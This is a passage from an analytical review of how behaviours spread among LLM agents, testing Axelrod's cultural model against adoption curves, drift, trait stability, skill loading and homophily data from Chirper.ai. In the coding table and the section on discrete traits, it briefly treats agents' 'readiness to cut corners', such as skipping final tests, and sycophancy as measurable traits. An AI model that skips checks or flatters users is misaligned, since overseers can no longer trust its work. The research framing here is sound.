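The curve is steepest at the start, where its slope is c, and flattens from then on. It has no S-shape for any number of agents or features. (Plotted against the logarithm of time it does look like an S, so the axes need checking.)

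The solution of the voter model in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) supports this result. It covers a large population in which everyone can copy everyone and any number of agents are committed to either side. With one agent committed to the new trait and none to the old, it gives the same curve, with c = 1 and N instead of N − 1 in the exponent.

Their work also covers agents that never change their behaviour. With one committed to the old behaviour and one to the new, the share of adopters never settles. Over a long period it is equally likely to take any value between none and all, so it averages one half. An LLM agent whose instructions fix the old behaviour could be one of these committed agents. An average curve that levels off halfway therefore doesn't prove that borders have frozen, as they do in the fragmented regime.

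All these curves are averages, and a single run can look quite different. Tilles and Fontanari averaged 10,000 runs for most of their curves. Suppose half of 100 identical agents with five features have adopted the innovation. In the next unit of time, about 20 agents take it up from other adopters and about 20 adopters drop it, while the innovator itself adds only 0.4 adopters on average. The number of adopters in one run therefore moves up and down mostly by chance. A record of one real population corresponds to a single run, so it can also differ from the average curve.

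### If adopters never go back

The S-curve of the textbooks comes from a different assumption. In a simple contagion, one contact with an adopter is enough to pass on a behaviour, and in the standard version adopters never revert. Without the loss term, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c(A + 1)(N − 1 − A)/(N − 1).

Every adopter now adds to the growth, which is nearly exponential at first and slows only when few agents without the innovation remain. The solution is the logistic curve, the standard mathematical S. For 100 identical agents with five features, the two equations give these times:

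| Share of the other agents that have adopted | Time if adopters can revert | Time if they never revert |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 3 |
| 50% | 86 | 6 |
| 90% | 285 | 8 |

The chance of copying at each meeting is the same in both columns. When agents can't revert, the population reaches half adoption fifteen times as fast, and the curve is S-shaped instead of flattening throughout. But the logistic curve also depends on any agent being able to meet any other. On a ring of identical agents, when adoption is irreversible, the stretch of adopters grows at both ends at a constant speed, so the curve is a straight line until the ends meet.

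An LLM agent that stops running soon after copying something never reverts, but this alone does not make the population's adoption curve logistic. New agents with older habits have the same effect on the curve as adopters who revert. If newcomers use a name piece only as often as it appears in recent names, as they roughly did on the German wikis, its share doesn't grow on average.

Pineda and colleagues combined irreversible adoption with Axelrod's rule. In their model, the innovation is a piece of news instead of a trait. Agents pass it on with a probability proportional to their similarity and never forget it. Meanwhile, their cultures keep changing by Axelrod's rule. With three features, more traits per feature always reduced the number of agents reached. They counted only how many agents the news eventually reached, so their results don't show whether the growth was S-shaped.

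### Three curves that look alike

Research on the spread of behaviour uses at least three kinds of curve that are often S-shaped and easy to confuse.

| Curve | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | How to obtain one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption curve | Time | Number of adopters | Count the adopters in a population at one moment |
| Response curve | Number of an agent's peers that have adopted | Probability that the agent adopts | Test an agent repeatedly with the same number of adopting peers |
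| Tipping curve | Share of agents committed or seeded at the start | Final share of adopters | Run a whole population to the end |

The shape of a model's response, adoption or tipping curve does not determine the shape of the other two. In the voter model, the response curve is a straight line, since an agent with twice as many adopting neighbours is twice as likely to adopt. Axelrod's model has the same straight line in its last stage, but its adoption curve can be concave (always flattening) or S-shaped, depending on K and q. Its tipping curve has neither shape, because in a finite, connected population whose borders do not freeze, a single committed agent eventually wins over everyone. The final share is therefore 100 percent for any committed share above zero.

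Step-shaped individual responses can also produce an adoption curve that is not S-shaped. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2016) gives an example in which each agent adopts once a certain share of the population has done so. Each agent's response curve is therefore a step, but the adoption curve has no S-shape and levels off at half the population. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured S-shaped response curves for language models, but these also do not determine the shape of adoption over time.

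*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, August 2026) shows how the curves can become mixed up. The study uses simulations to investigate how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. Each agent has one of two conventions. Ordinary agents switch to whichever convention was more common among their neighbours in the current and remembered time steps. Committed agents never switch, but they can move by swapping places with an ordinary neighbour.

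Shymanski and colleagues ran 50 simulations with different committed shares for each of 432 combinations of settings, and recorded the final share of agents with the new convention. They fitted a logistic curve to the response of the ordinary agents. The tipping threshold is the committed share at which half of all agents end up with the new convention. On a standard square lattice, the threshold was 35 percent if the committed agents stayed in place and 12 percent if they moved in one time step out of ten.

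Shymanski and colleagues write that their curves "reproduce exactly this shape", referring to Rogers's S-curve. They liken the steepness of the fitted curve to the sharpness of his take-off phase, and its midpoint to the point at which the early majority begins to adopt. But Rogers's curve follows one population through time, while each point on theirs is the outcome of a separate run, with the number of committed agents increasing from left to right.

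In the study's simulations, the threshold fell when runs lasted longer, and in many settings the new convention always won in the end. The position of the tipping curve therefore depends on when the experimenter stops the run. The study also plots true adoption curves, which show adoption over time, and these are not smooth S-curves. They dip where ordinary agents return to the old convention after a committed neighbour has moved away. A committed minority may well produce S-shaped growth over time, but a logistic fit to final outcomes is not evidence that it does.

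### Why an S-curve does not identify a mechanism

Even a true adoption curve with a clear S-shape fits many explanations. The review *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) describes three: adoption times follow a bell curve, adopters pass the behaviour on by contagion, or agents need different numbers of earlier adopters before they join in, with these thresholds following a normal distribution. Adoption times can follow a bell curve without any copying, for example if agents run into the same obstacle at roughly the same time and each find the same way around it. *Service adoption spreading in online social networks* (2017) similarly notes that social influence, homophily and a shared environment can produce the same large-scale data.

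The lack of an S-shape is no better as evidence against copying. If agents adopt independently at a constant rate λ, the share of adopters is 1 − exp(−λt). Young shows that independent adoption never produces an S-shaped curve, even if the rate varies from agent to agent, because the fastest agents adopt first and leave the slower ones behind. But if identical agents can all copy one another and adopt only by copying, their average curve is also 1 − exp(−λt), with λ equal to c/(N − 1).

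The point at which adoption accelerates can sometimes help distinguish between possible mechanisms. Young plots two S-curves that look almost identical, although one comes from simple contagion and the other cannot. In a large, well-mixed population whose members never revert, adoption through simple contagion cannot accelerate once half the population has adopted, however much the agents differ, but it can in models based on thresholds or on learning from others' results. Young still calls this kind of analysis "not an identification strategy" and no replacement for data on individuals.

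Biologists who study animal culture also now broadly agree that the shape of the adoption curve is unreliable evidence of social learning, according to Whiten and Rutz (2025) in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*. Researchers once took an S-curve as a sign of social learning and a straight line as a sign that each animal had learned alone. They now test whether a behaviour spreads along known social ties. A feeding technique spread among humpback whales over 26 years, from one or two animals to 241 of 653 identified individuals, and one such analysis confirmed that it had followed the whales' social ties. For chimpanzees that used moss as a sponge, researchers even had records of which animals had watched which others do it.

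Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, tested how much such individual data can reveal. They simulated random networks of 1,000 agents with a mix of spontaneous adoption, simple contagion, and complex contagion, which needs reinforcement from several peers. Given the parameters of each mechanism and the times at which an agent and its neighbours had adopted, they identified the right mechanism in 87 percent of cases on average, compared with 33 percent by guessing. Simple and complex contagion were hardest to tell apart when both spread fast, because an agent then tends to adopt right after its first neighbour under either mechanism.

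The software that runs LLM agents can store every prompt, and so record what each agent had read before it adopted a behaviour. Few studies of people or animals have such a detailed record. But the record needs to cover more than one behaviour, because Hébert-Dufresne (2019), in *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement*, showed that simple contagions that affect one another's spread can look just like a complex contagion. If agents that have adopted a label from a wiki page are also quicker to adopt the answer format used there, someone studying only the format could conclude that agents need to see it several times, when one exposure is enough for those that already use the label.

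## Are an agent's behaviours discrete and lasting traits?

Axelrod's model assumes that an agent has exactly one of q traits on each feature and keeps it until it copies another from a neighbour. The thresholds for q and the number of features, F, can be applied only if a researcher can count features and traits. Frozen borders last only if agents change solely by copying.

### Four behaviours coded as features

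To apply the model to LLM agents, a researcher must decide what counts as a feature, which traits it has and which agents count as adopters. The table lists these choices for four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Features | Traits (q) | Adopter | How an observer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name for an object | One per object | The names in use | An agent that uses the new name | Search its output |
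| Installed skill file | One per skill | Two: installed or not | An agent that has the file | List the files in its skills folder |
| Tone of writing | As many as the researcher chooses | None until someone divides a scale | An agent beyond a chosen point on the scale | Rate many of its texts |
| Readiness to cut corners | One per kind of shortcut | None, since it is a rate | An agent whose rate exceeds a chosen level | Offer the same shortcut many times and count |

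F is the number of features on the researcher's list, so no single behaviour has its own F. A researcher who splits tone into formality, warmth and confidence adds two to F. In the model, a higher F favours consensus, so the split affects the prediction even though the agents haven't changed.

The names an agent uses fit the model best, because a text either contains "R4" or it does not. But an agent may write "R4" in one line and "round 4" in the next, so the observer needs a rule, such as counting only the latest use.

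A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of task, with a main file named SKILL.md. According to *@skills* (2026), an agent takes on a skill when someone copies this folder into the agent's skills directory. Having a skill therefore looks discrete, but an agent can have a skill without using it. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), only the skill's name and a description of at most 1,024 characters enter the context at the start, and the instructions follow if the agent selects the skill for its task. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) calls this selection probabilistic, whereas the skill always loads when a user invokes it by name.

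*mimeo* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had skills compiled from the public material of four experts. The agents loaded the skill in only 5 of 16 runs (31 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 14 to 56 percent). All 16 runs count as adoption if that means having the file, but only five do if it means using the skill. The gap between having and using skills widens when a job needs several. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an agent with an independent 60 percent chance of loading each of four skills will load all four only 13 percent of the time.

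Tone and corner-cutting don't divide naturally into discrete traits. If an observer splits a scale from 0 to 100 at 50, agents at 49 and 51 count as different, while agents at 51 and 99 count as the same. One agent may skip its final tests in 5 percent of tasks and another in 60 percent, but whether either counts as a corner-cutter depends on the cut-off someone picks.

### Behaviour as a probability

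A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software normally picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and a different prompt changes the probabilities. For a given prompt, an LLM agent has a probability of showing each of a feature's q traits, and these probabilities add up to 1. An agent in Axelrod's model is the special case in which one probability is 1 and the rest are 0.

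How close real agents come to this case depends on how much detail the observer records. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models carry out 19 tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same input. The order in which a model used its tools had an average similarity score of 0.87 between runs, where 1 means identical. The details it entered into the tools, such as search terms and dates, scored 0.69. The final answers matched word for word in fewer than 5 percent of cases. When the task was ambiguous, the score fell to 0.79 for tool order and 0.52 for the details entered.

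Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. Each set of ten runs produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the exact figures may be out of date.

Suppose an agent shows a certain behaviour in 30 percent of its outputs, and that nothing about the agent ever changes. An observer who codes it from single outputs gets the following results:

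- From one output, the observer codes the agent as an adopter with a chance of 30 percent.
- Two successive outputs lead to different codes with a chance of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 percent.
- Over ten outputs, the agent seems to switch 9 × 0.42, or about 3.8 times on average.
- Two such agents seem to match on the feature with a chance of 0.3² + 0.7², or 58 percent, although they are identical.

In a population of 100 such agents, the observer counts about 30 adopters each time, but between two counts about 21 agents seem to take up the behaviour and 21 seem to drop it. Real copying can produce a similar number of changes. If 100 agents with five features differ only in this behaviour, and half of them have adopted it, Axelrod's rule produces about 20 changes in each direction per unit of time.

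If traits last, an agent that showed the behaviour in one count is more likely than the others to show it in the next. If the agents are identical and the variation is only sampling noise, those that showed it and those that didn't will both show it 30 percent of the time in the next count. A difference between the two groups may mean that agents switch between lasting traits, or that some agents have higher fixed rates than others. An observer can distinguish these by waiting longer between counts, since switching gradually erases the difference and fixed rates leave it unchanged.

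More samples per agent also help. If the observer takes ten outputs and codes the agent by the majority, an agent that shows the behaviour 30 percent of the time counts as an adopter only about 5 percent of the time. But a rise from 5 to 45 percent then goes unnoticed, so it is better to record the rate itself, which takes many samples. Lee and colleagues need 60 trials with no misses to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent uses a skill more than 95 percent of the time. In Mehta's data, single-run evaluations put models in the wrong order 29 percent of the time.

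### What random switching does to a population

If only the observer sees sampling noise, it distorts the count of adopters without affecting the spread. But LLM agents read one another's outputs, not the probabilities behind them, so the noise can affect the spread too. An agent that nearly always writes "round 4" may write "R4" once on a shared page, and other agents can then copy it. The closest equivalent in the model is what Axelrod called drift, in which a trait changes without a neighbour's influence.

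Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues, in *Global culture* (2003), tested how drift affects a population that has frozen into many cultures. Their grid had 100 by 100 agents, with ten features and 60 traits per feature, which put it in the fragmented regime. Once the grid had frozen, they changed one trait of one agent at random, let the grid freeze again, and repeated this many times. The largest culture grew until it filled the whole grid.

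For agents on a line, it can be proved that frozen diversity is only provisionally stable. The proof uses the number of features on which each pair of neighbours agrees, added up over all pairs. When an agent copies a feature from a neighbour, it gains one agreement with that neighbour and loses at most one with the neighbour on its other side, so the total never falls. Complete consensus has the highest possible total. A frozen mixture of cultures has a lower one, and a random change can start the population changing again.

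Next, they let drift and copying happen together. After each event, with probability r, the simulation gave a random agent a random trait on a random feature. The threshold in q disappeared. What now decided between consensus and fragmentation was how r compared with the time the population needed to deal with one random change. They estimated this time as follows:

1. All agents are identical except for one that has just changed a trait. Let x be the number of agents with the deviating trait, so that x starts at 1.
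2. If any agent can meet any other, an event changes x with a chance of about 2x(N − x)/N². An increase and a decrease are equally likely.
3. The average number of events until the deviation has either died out or taken over is N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)), which is roughly N ln N.

The critical rate is therefore about 1/(N ln N). If random changes are rarer than this, the population usually absorbs each one before the next arrives, and one culture dominates. More frequent changes accumulate and keep the population diverse. When Klemm and colleagues plotted simulations with different numbers of agents and traits against r(1 − 1/q)N ln N, the results fell on a single curve. The factor 1 − 1/q accounts for random changes that pick the trait the agent already has.

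Since a unit of time has N events, r is also the chance that a given agent changes at random per unit of time. The critical rate is about 0.002 for 100 agents and about 0.00001 for 10,000 agents. De Sanctis and Galla (2007), in *Effects of noise and confidence thresholds in nominal and metric Axelrod dynamics*, simulated 100 agents at rates above and below 0.002. The agents had ten features with 100 traits per feature, and would freeze into small cultures without drift. At a rate of 0.01, the largest culture soon settled at about 10 percent of the agents. At 0.001 and below, it reached 80 to 100 percent, but only after a long time.

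Drift changes the prediction for an innovation that has stopped at the borders around its innovator. In a small population with very rare drift, the borders eventually open and the innovation can spread further, even if q is far above the usual threshold. But if each agent switches to a random trait once in a hundred chances and keeps it, the drift rate is already well above the critical rate for a population of 100, and no culture lasts. In very large populations, almost any amount of drift has this effect. The review *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation* describes the resulting diversity as sustained by noise, with cultures that keep changing instead of freezing. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) refers to the model's "fragility" in the presence of noise.

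Klemm and colleagues found that the size of the largest culture depended on r, q and N in the same way when agents copied their neighbours regardless of similarity. So in a population with drift, the size of the largest culture is no evidence that similarity affects who copies whom.

### Traits on a scale

Behaviours such as tone suggest another change to the model, which is to let agents agree more or less closely. De Sanctis and Galla numbered the traits from 1 to q and measured the distance between two agents as

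d = √( Σ (difference on each feature)² / (F(q − 1)²) ).

The distance is 0 for identical agents and 1 for agents at opposite ends on every feature. Two neighbours can interact if their distance is below a tolerance, and one then copies one of the other's traits exactly, as before. The population reached consensus if the tolerance was above about 0.4 and stayed fragmented if it was lower. The numbers of features and traits made little difference.

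Consensus begins at a tolerance of about 0.4 because that is roughly the tolerance at which a typical pair of neighbours can interact. If two agents have random positions on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared difference between them averages 1/6. The typical distance between two random agents is the square root of this, about 0.41, for any number of features. De Sanctis and Galla found similar behaviour when traits could take any value on the scale, and when two agents met halfway instead of one copying the other.

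*Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model* (Campos, Reia and Fontanari, 2025) stays closer to Axelrod's model. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1, and two agents match on it if their values differ by at most a tolerance d. The rest of the rule is unchanged. Two random values match with probability 2d − d². In Axelrod's model, where each feature has q possible traits, that probability is 1/q, so setting the two equal converts any d into an equivalent number of traits.

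| Features | Threshold for d | Equivalent q | Threshold with discrete traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.078 | 6.6 | between 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 16.4 | between 15 and 16 |

The threshold for three features comes from Reia and colleagues and is converted into q with the same formula. In both rows, the graded model switches between consensus and fragmentation close to where the discrete one does. Campos and colleagues had concluded that the number of separate cultures per agent falls smoothly to zero as tolerance increases. The same three researchers corrected this in the 2026 paper. Using larger grids, and medians instead of averages, they found a sudden drop, from about 0.09 cultures per agent with two features and 0.53 with three. A graded scale therefore still produces an abrupt change between consensus and fragmentation at about the same point, at least when agents copy exactly.

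Counting adopters becomes harder. Agents at 0.50 and 0.62 may both match an agent at 0.56 but not each other, so a culture can extend along a chain of matching neighbours whose ends have little in common. Some agents may also match an innovation before anyone has copied it. If the innovator's value is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.05, about 10 percent of a random population already match. None of the three papers follows a single innovation over time, so whether the adoption curves still hold is an open question.

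The closest test is a simulation by De Sanctis and Galla in which 5 percent of 400 agents began at one end of every scale and hardly ever changed. These agents pulled the population's average opinion towards their end. Without them, the average settled at a random point.

Copying errors can draw traits towards particular values even when the model has no built-in preference for them. In a second set of simulations, Campos and colleagues let agents copy a neighbour's value approximately instead of exactly. With a tolerance of 0.1, traits gathered around 0.1 or 0.9. Copies are most likely to stay within the tolerance at those values, because the nearby end of the scale limits errors on one side. With more error or more agents, the population often failed to freeze. If AI agents imitate one another's tone only approximately, a drift towards one end of the scale doesn't necessarily mean that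 they prefer it.

### How long an adopted behaviour lasts

In Axelrod's model an adopted trait needs no storage. In an LLM agent, how long it lasts depends on where it is.

If a behaviour exists only in the context, clearing the context returns the agent to the base model's default behaviour, and some behaviours depend almost entirely on that default. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models four behavioural tasks under 54 combinations of settings. Each model did every task twice, once straight after a questionnaire in the same conversation and once in a new conversation. The correlation between the two results was 0.98 for implicit bias (stereotyped word associations), 0.45 for honesty about confidence, 0.41 for risk-taking and −0.02 for sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). The settings that produced more bias were therefore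 nearly the same with or without the earlier conversation, while for sycophancy there was almost no relationship between the two results. These correlations compare relative scores, so even 0.98 does not mean that the level of bias was the same.

A stored memory outlasts a cleared context, but it affects behaviour only if the harness puts it back into the prompt. For skills, this is partly guaranteed, because the software adds the name and description of every installed skill to the agent's instructions at the start of each session. The agent can then choose a skill again even if it has no record of having used it.

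A change to a model's weights lasts longest. When a developer retrains a model, thousands of agents may change a trait at once without having met a neighbour that had it. Axelrod's rule has no equivalent, since it changes one agent at a time.

Clearing the context can reset many features at once, whereas drift changes them one at a time. In a variation on their experiment, Klemm and colleagues gave one agent at a time new random traits on all its features. Diversity then survived as long as q was above a threshold. Replacing old agents with fresh ones may therefore preserve borders that occasional single changes would dissolve, although real newcomers share a base model and their traits are not random.

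Behaviour can also fade while the context is still there. In *Stable Personas* (2026), language models played characters through 18 turns of conversation. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' descriptions of themselves hardly changed, but observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed the most pronounced characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the form of the instructions. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), 50 separate runs gave exactly the same score for 30 percent of the combinations of question and condition, but the scores of four out of five models rose over nine neutral exchanges within one conversation. Neither change required copying another agent.

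### How stable are the traits of language models?

The largest test so far uses records of agents at work. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 of them, covering 80 models and 12 types of task, and analysed a sample of 27,803. They defined 318 candidate features, such as how often an agent plans, or how often it uses words like "always". After adjusting for the task and the harness, they applied three tests in turn:

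- 179 features were stable for the same model on the same type of task.
- 118 of these also ranked models in a similar order across tasks.
- 79 of those also distinguished one model from another.

Agents do have lasting tendencies, but these are differences in how often an agent does something, not traits it either has or lacks, and the tests were fairly lenient. A feature passed the last test if differences between models accounted for at least 10 percent of its remaining variation, which leaves up to 90 percent between runs of the same model. The 79 features also overlap so much that Zhao and colleagues could summarise them as six broader factors, so a researcher who set F to 79 would count many tendencies several times.

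*PTCBENCH* (2026) found that language models gave much the same answers to personality questions in repeated trials under neutral conditions, but their answers shifted when the researchers placed them in different imagined locations. The shifts were largest in systems built from several agents. In one of these, AutoGen, the score for conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several locations.

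Agents' behaviour has to be observed, because their own reports of it are unreliable. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their choices in tasks. Only about 24 percent of the associations between the two were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those went in the direction seen in people, where chance would give 50 percent. Telling the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness but had no significant effect on their sycophancy.

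One objection is that these questionnaires describe people, not language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) therefore used traits derived from the behaviour of language models, but the models' self-reports matched their behaviour only for verbosity. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found large gaps between self-reports and behaviour in 25 models, even when each scenario closely followed a statement in the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues had more success with questions about specific behaviours. When the questions and the behavioural test were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do, except for implicit bias. When they were in separate conversations, this held for only two of the 11 models. A survey that asks agents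 whether they have adopted a practice may therefore measure little more than what they say about it.

### Where discrete coding works

Axelrod's coding of behaviours as discrete, lasting traits is still a reasonable simplification for some behaviours. A skill file is either in the folder or not, and it stays there until someone removes it. A fixed convention, such as a file format that other software requires, leaves little room for partial agreement. Even the order in which agents used their tools was fairly repeatable in Yagubyan's tests.

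The existing reruns of Axelrod's grid with language models, by Wang and colleagues and in *YuLan-OneSim*, both gave each of 100 agents a written profile with five features and five possible values for each. Because the experimenters supplied these discrete traits, the reruns test how agents change such a profile, not whether their ordinary behaviour consists of discrete traits.

For skills, a researcher can separate the discrete trait from the probability by recording which agents have the file and how often each one uses it. If every agent has a skill but uses it in 31 percent of tasks, as in the *mimeo* experiment, a count based on one task per agent levels off at about 31 percent. Without a record of which agents have the file, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the skill had stopped spreading after reaching about 31 percent of agents.

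## Does similarity decide who influences whom?

Even if agents have discrete and lasting traits, Axelrod's predictions also depend on agents influencing each other more often the more alike they are, and never if they have nothing in common. Without that last condition, several cultures can't survive side by side in his model.

### Three meanings of homophily

Researchers use "homophily" for at least three tendencies:

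- **Choice of contacts:** agents form links with others who resemble them.
- **Frequency of interaction:** agents deal more often with those of their contacts who resemble them.
- **Persuasion:** agents copy a trait more readily from a similar agent than from a different one, after equal contact with both.

In Axelrod's model, the grid fixes each agent's contacts. Similarity sets only the chance that two neighbours interact, and therefore how often they do.

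In Axelrod's model, neighbours who are more similar interact more often. The population would change in exactly the same way if neighbours always interacted but copying succeeded only with a probability equal to their similarity. Someone who sees only the traits therefore cannot tell whether similarity makes contact more frequent or persuasion more likely. With LLM agents, it is possible to tell, because the software can record what each agent read. If an agent read about a trait and didn't adopt it, the agent had contact with the trait but wasn't persuaded.

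The rule protects diversity because neighbours with nothing in common never copy each other, not because copying becomes gradually more likely as similarity rises above zero. Suppose that neighbours with nothing in common copied each other in 1 percent of their meetings. A border of ten neighbouring pairs has about five meetings per unit of time, so the first trait would cross after about 20 units. Most crossings would be reversed, since the agent's other neighbours still have the old trait, but no border would be permanent.

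### Do LLM agents choose similar contacts?

Most of the evidence comes from Chirper.ai, a social network similar to X on which every account is an LLM agent. A person writes a short backstory describing each agent, and the software then runs the agent without further human input. It repeatedly prompts the agent to choose an action, such as posting, replying, searching for posts by keyword, listing trending posts or following another account. Each agent has a memory of its past posts and actions.

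Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents, written between April 2023 and May 2024. They converted each post into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, averaged these lists for each agent, and compared agents by cosine similarity. They then used the network of who follows whom to divide the agents into communities. On average, agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community as to random agents outside it.

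Agents in a community may have grown alike only after they connected, so Hashemi and Macy also compared them at the time of following. Agents were on average 1.91 times as similar to the accounts they followed as to accounts they were not connected to. They describe this as agents being 1.91 times "more likely to follow similar Chirpers", but the figure is a ratio of average similarities, not of probabilities. The formula sets no cut-off date for the posts. If it includes posts written after the follow, part of the measured similarity may come from later influence.

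Even a clean figure would not prove that agents prefer similar accounts. An agent can follow only the accounts it comes across, and one with a backstory about cats may well search for posts about cats. It would then end up with similar contacts even if it followed every account it found.

The strength of homophily also depends on the feature. Hashemi and Macy measured it by assortativity, which is 0 if links are unrelated to a trait and 1 if they join only agents that share it. Assortativity for toxic language was 0.064, about half the level in comparable human networks. For politics it was 0.13, compared with 0.58 in a human network. Yet links between liberal and conservative agents were only 0.34 times as common as expected, compared with 0.53 for people, which suggests that the agents were more divided than people.

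Group size may explain the contradiction. The political sample had 1,678 liberal agents and 310 conservative ones. The figures are consistent if the expected number of links is based on these head counts and liberal agents accounted for about 94 percent of the link ends. About 91 percent of links would then join like-minded agents, but about 89 percent would do so even if agents ignored politics. On this reading, political homophily on Chirper was weak.

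Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, studied how new links formed on the same platform. They used a language model to score each agent's posts every week on a scale from masculine-coded to feminine-coded language. Their main sample had about 20,000 agents and 1.5 million original posts. In every week of the year, agents that followed each other had more similar scores than linked agents in randomised networks.

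Agents did not consistently favour similar accounts when making new links, though. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation in score lowered the odds of a new follow by 17.5 percent. In weeks 9 to 16 there was no clear effect, and in weeks 17 to 32 agents were slightly more likely to follow accounts that differed from them. The preference for similar accounts returned only towards the end of the year. Fadaei and colleagues suggest that similarity matters most while a network is sparse. But the platform also switched to different base models around July 2023, during weeks 9 to 16, so the shift may reflect the new models rather than a change in the role of similarity.

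Experiments with generated networks test choice more directly. Fadaei and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues and by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert in which language models formed links based on descriptions that included gender, age, religion and politics. The resulting networks showed strong homophily. In Hashemi and Macy's comparison, links within a political camp were 1.69 times as common as expected in the networks of Chang and colleagues, against 1.40 in a human network. Language models therefore link similar people when the prompt labels them, and for politics they do so more than people do. This may only reflect what the models have learned about human friendships, and it doesn't show that an agent prefers to work with others that use the same file format or skills.

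### Do contacts become more alike?

Hashemi and Macy also looked for influence, and found that the similarity of connected agents rose about sixfold over a year. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the similarity must have started at no more than about 0.17. It also rose among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so shared backstories can't be the whole explanation. Meanwhile, the posts of agents with backstories became less like those backstories.

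This is consistent with influence, but the study describes no comparison with unconnected agents. If all agents drifted towards a common style, connected ones would become more alike without influencing one another. There are signs of such a drift, since the platform's posts became easier for detection software to recognise as machine-written over time. A change of base model could have a similar effect.

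In another test, Hashemi and Macy trained a model to predict whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative. Its score rose from 64 to 69 out of 100 when it had information about the agent's neighbours as well as the backstory. But neighbours' views would help with prediction even if agents chose like-minded contacts and were not influenced by them.

The analysis by Fadaei and colleagues deals better with changes that affect everybody. They modelled the change in an agent's language score from one week to the next as the sum of:

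- an effect of the agent's own score in the previous week
- an effect of the average score of the accounts it followed
- a constant for each agent, for its usual style
- a constant for each week, which absorbs any shift common to all agents.

The effect of the followed accounts was close to zero at first. In weeks 33 to 48 it was positive and statistically significant, so agents moved towards the style of the accounts they followed. In the last weeks it was still positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

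Neither Chirper study tests Axelrod's assumption that similar contacts have more influence than dissimilar ones. The regression gives every followed account the same weight. It also covers only one feature, while Axelrod's rule needs at least two, because agents' similarity on some features determines how often they copy a different feature. A researcher could use Chirper's records to test the assumption by listing the accounts whose posts an agent had read and checking whether the agent took up a new hashtag more readily from those that resembled it in other respects.

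### Two reruns of Axelrod's grid

Both reruns of Axelrod's grid with language models used five features with five traits each. In *YuLan-OneSim*, which presents a general simulator for social science, language models determine the agents' interactions from their profiles. Wang and colleagues built a research system, S-Researcher, on this simulator and had it design and run its own version of the experiment, in which agents differ in music, food, fashion, politics and leisure.

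| | Axelrod's rule | *YuLan-OneSim* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the run | When no agent can change | After 100 rounds | After 100 rounds |
| Cultures at the end | 1.0 on average | 35 to 40 | About 65 |
| Similarity of neighbours | 100% | Just over 50% by round 60, still rising | 60% or more for half of all pairs |

Both studies present their results as a reproduction of Axelrod's, because neighbours became more alike while many cultures remained. But with the five features and five traits per feature used in these studies, Axelrod's own rule leaves one culture on average. Even with fifteen traits per feature, it leaves only about twenty. The reruns therefore reproduce a general statement about his model, but not its results at the same settings.

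### Did the runs stop too soon?

The simplest explanation is that 100 rounds are not enough. A short calculation, which comes from neither study, shows roughly how many copies the original rule needs to produce a single culture:

1. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. With five features, there are 24,750 possible agreements between them.
2. At a random start with five traits per feature, a fifth of these agreements exist. A single culture has all of them, so 19,800 are missing.
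3. Suppose two neighbours differ on a feature. Let x agents have the trait of one and y agents that of the other. If the first copies the second, it loses x − 1 agreements and gains y. If the second copies the first, it loses y − 1 and gains x. Both are equally likely, so the average gain is exactly 1.
4. The population therefore needs about 19,800 copies on average. (Agents on the edge have fewer neighbours, so the figure is approximate.)

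If each agent has one chance to change per round, 100 rounds contain 10,000 chances. Even if agents copied at every chance, an average run would take about 200 rounds. Under Axelrod's rule, they copy much less often. At the start, only about 20 percent of chances lead to a copy.

The agents may have had more than one chance to copy per round. In a larger run with about 100,000 agents, *YuLan-OneSim* reports 2.9 events per agent per round. But its software counts every kind of agent action as an event, so a single interaction may involve several. Even if every event were a chance to copy, 100 agents would get about 29,000 chances in 100 rounds, and 69 percent of those would have to lead to copying.

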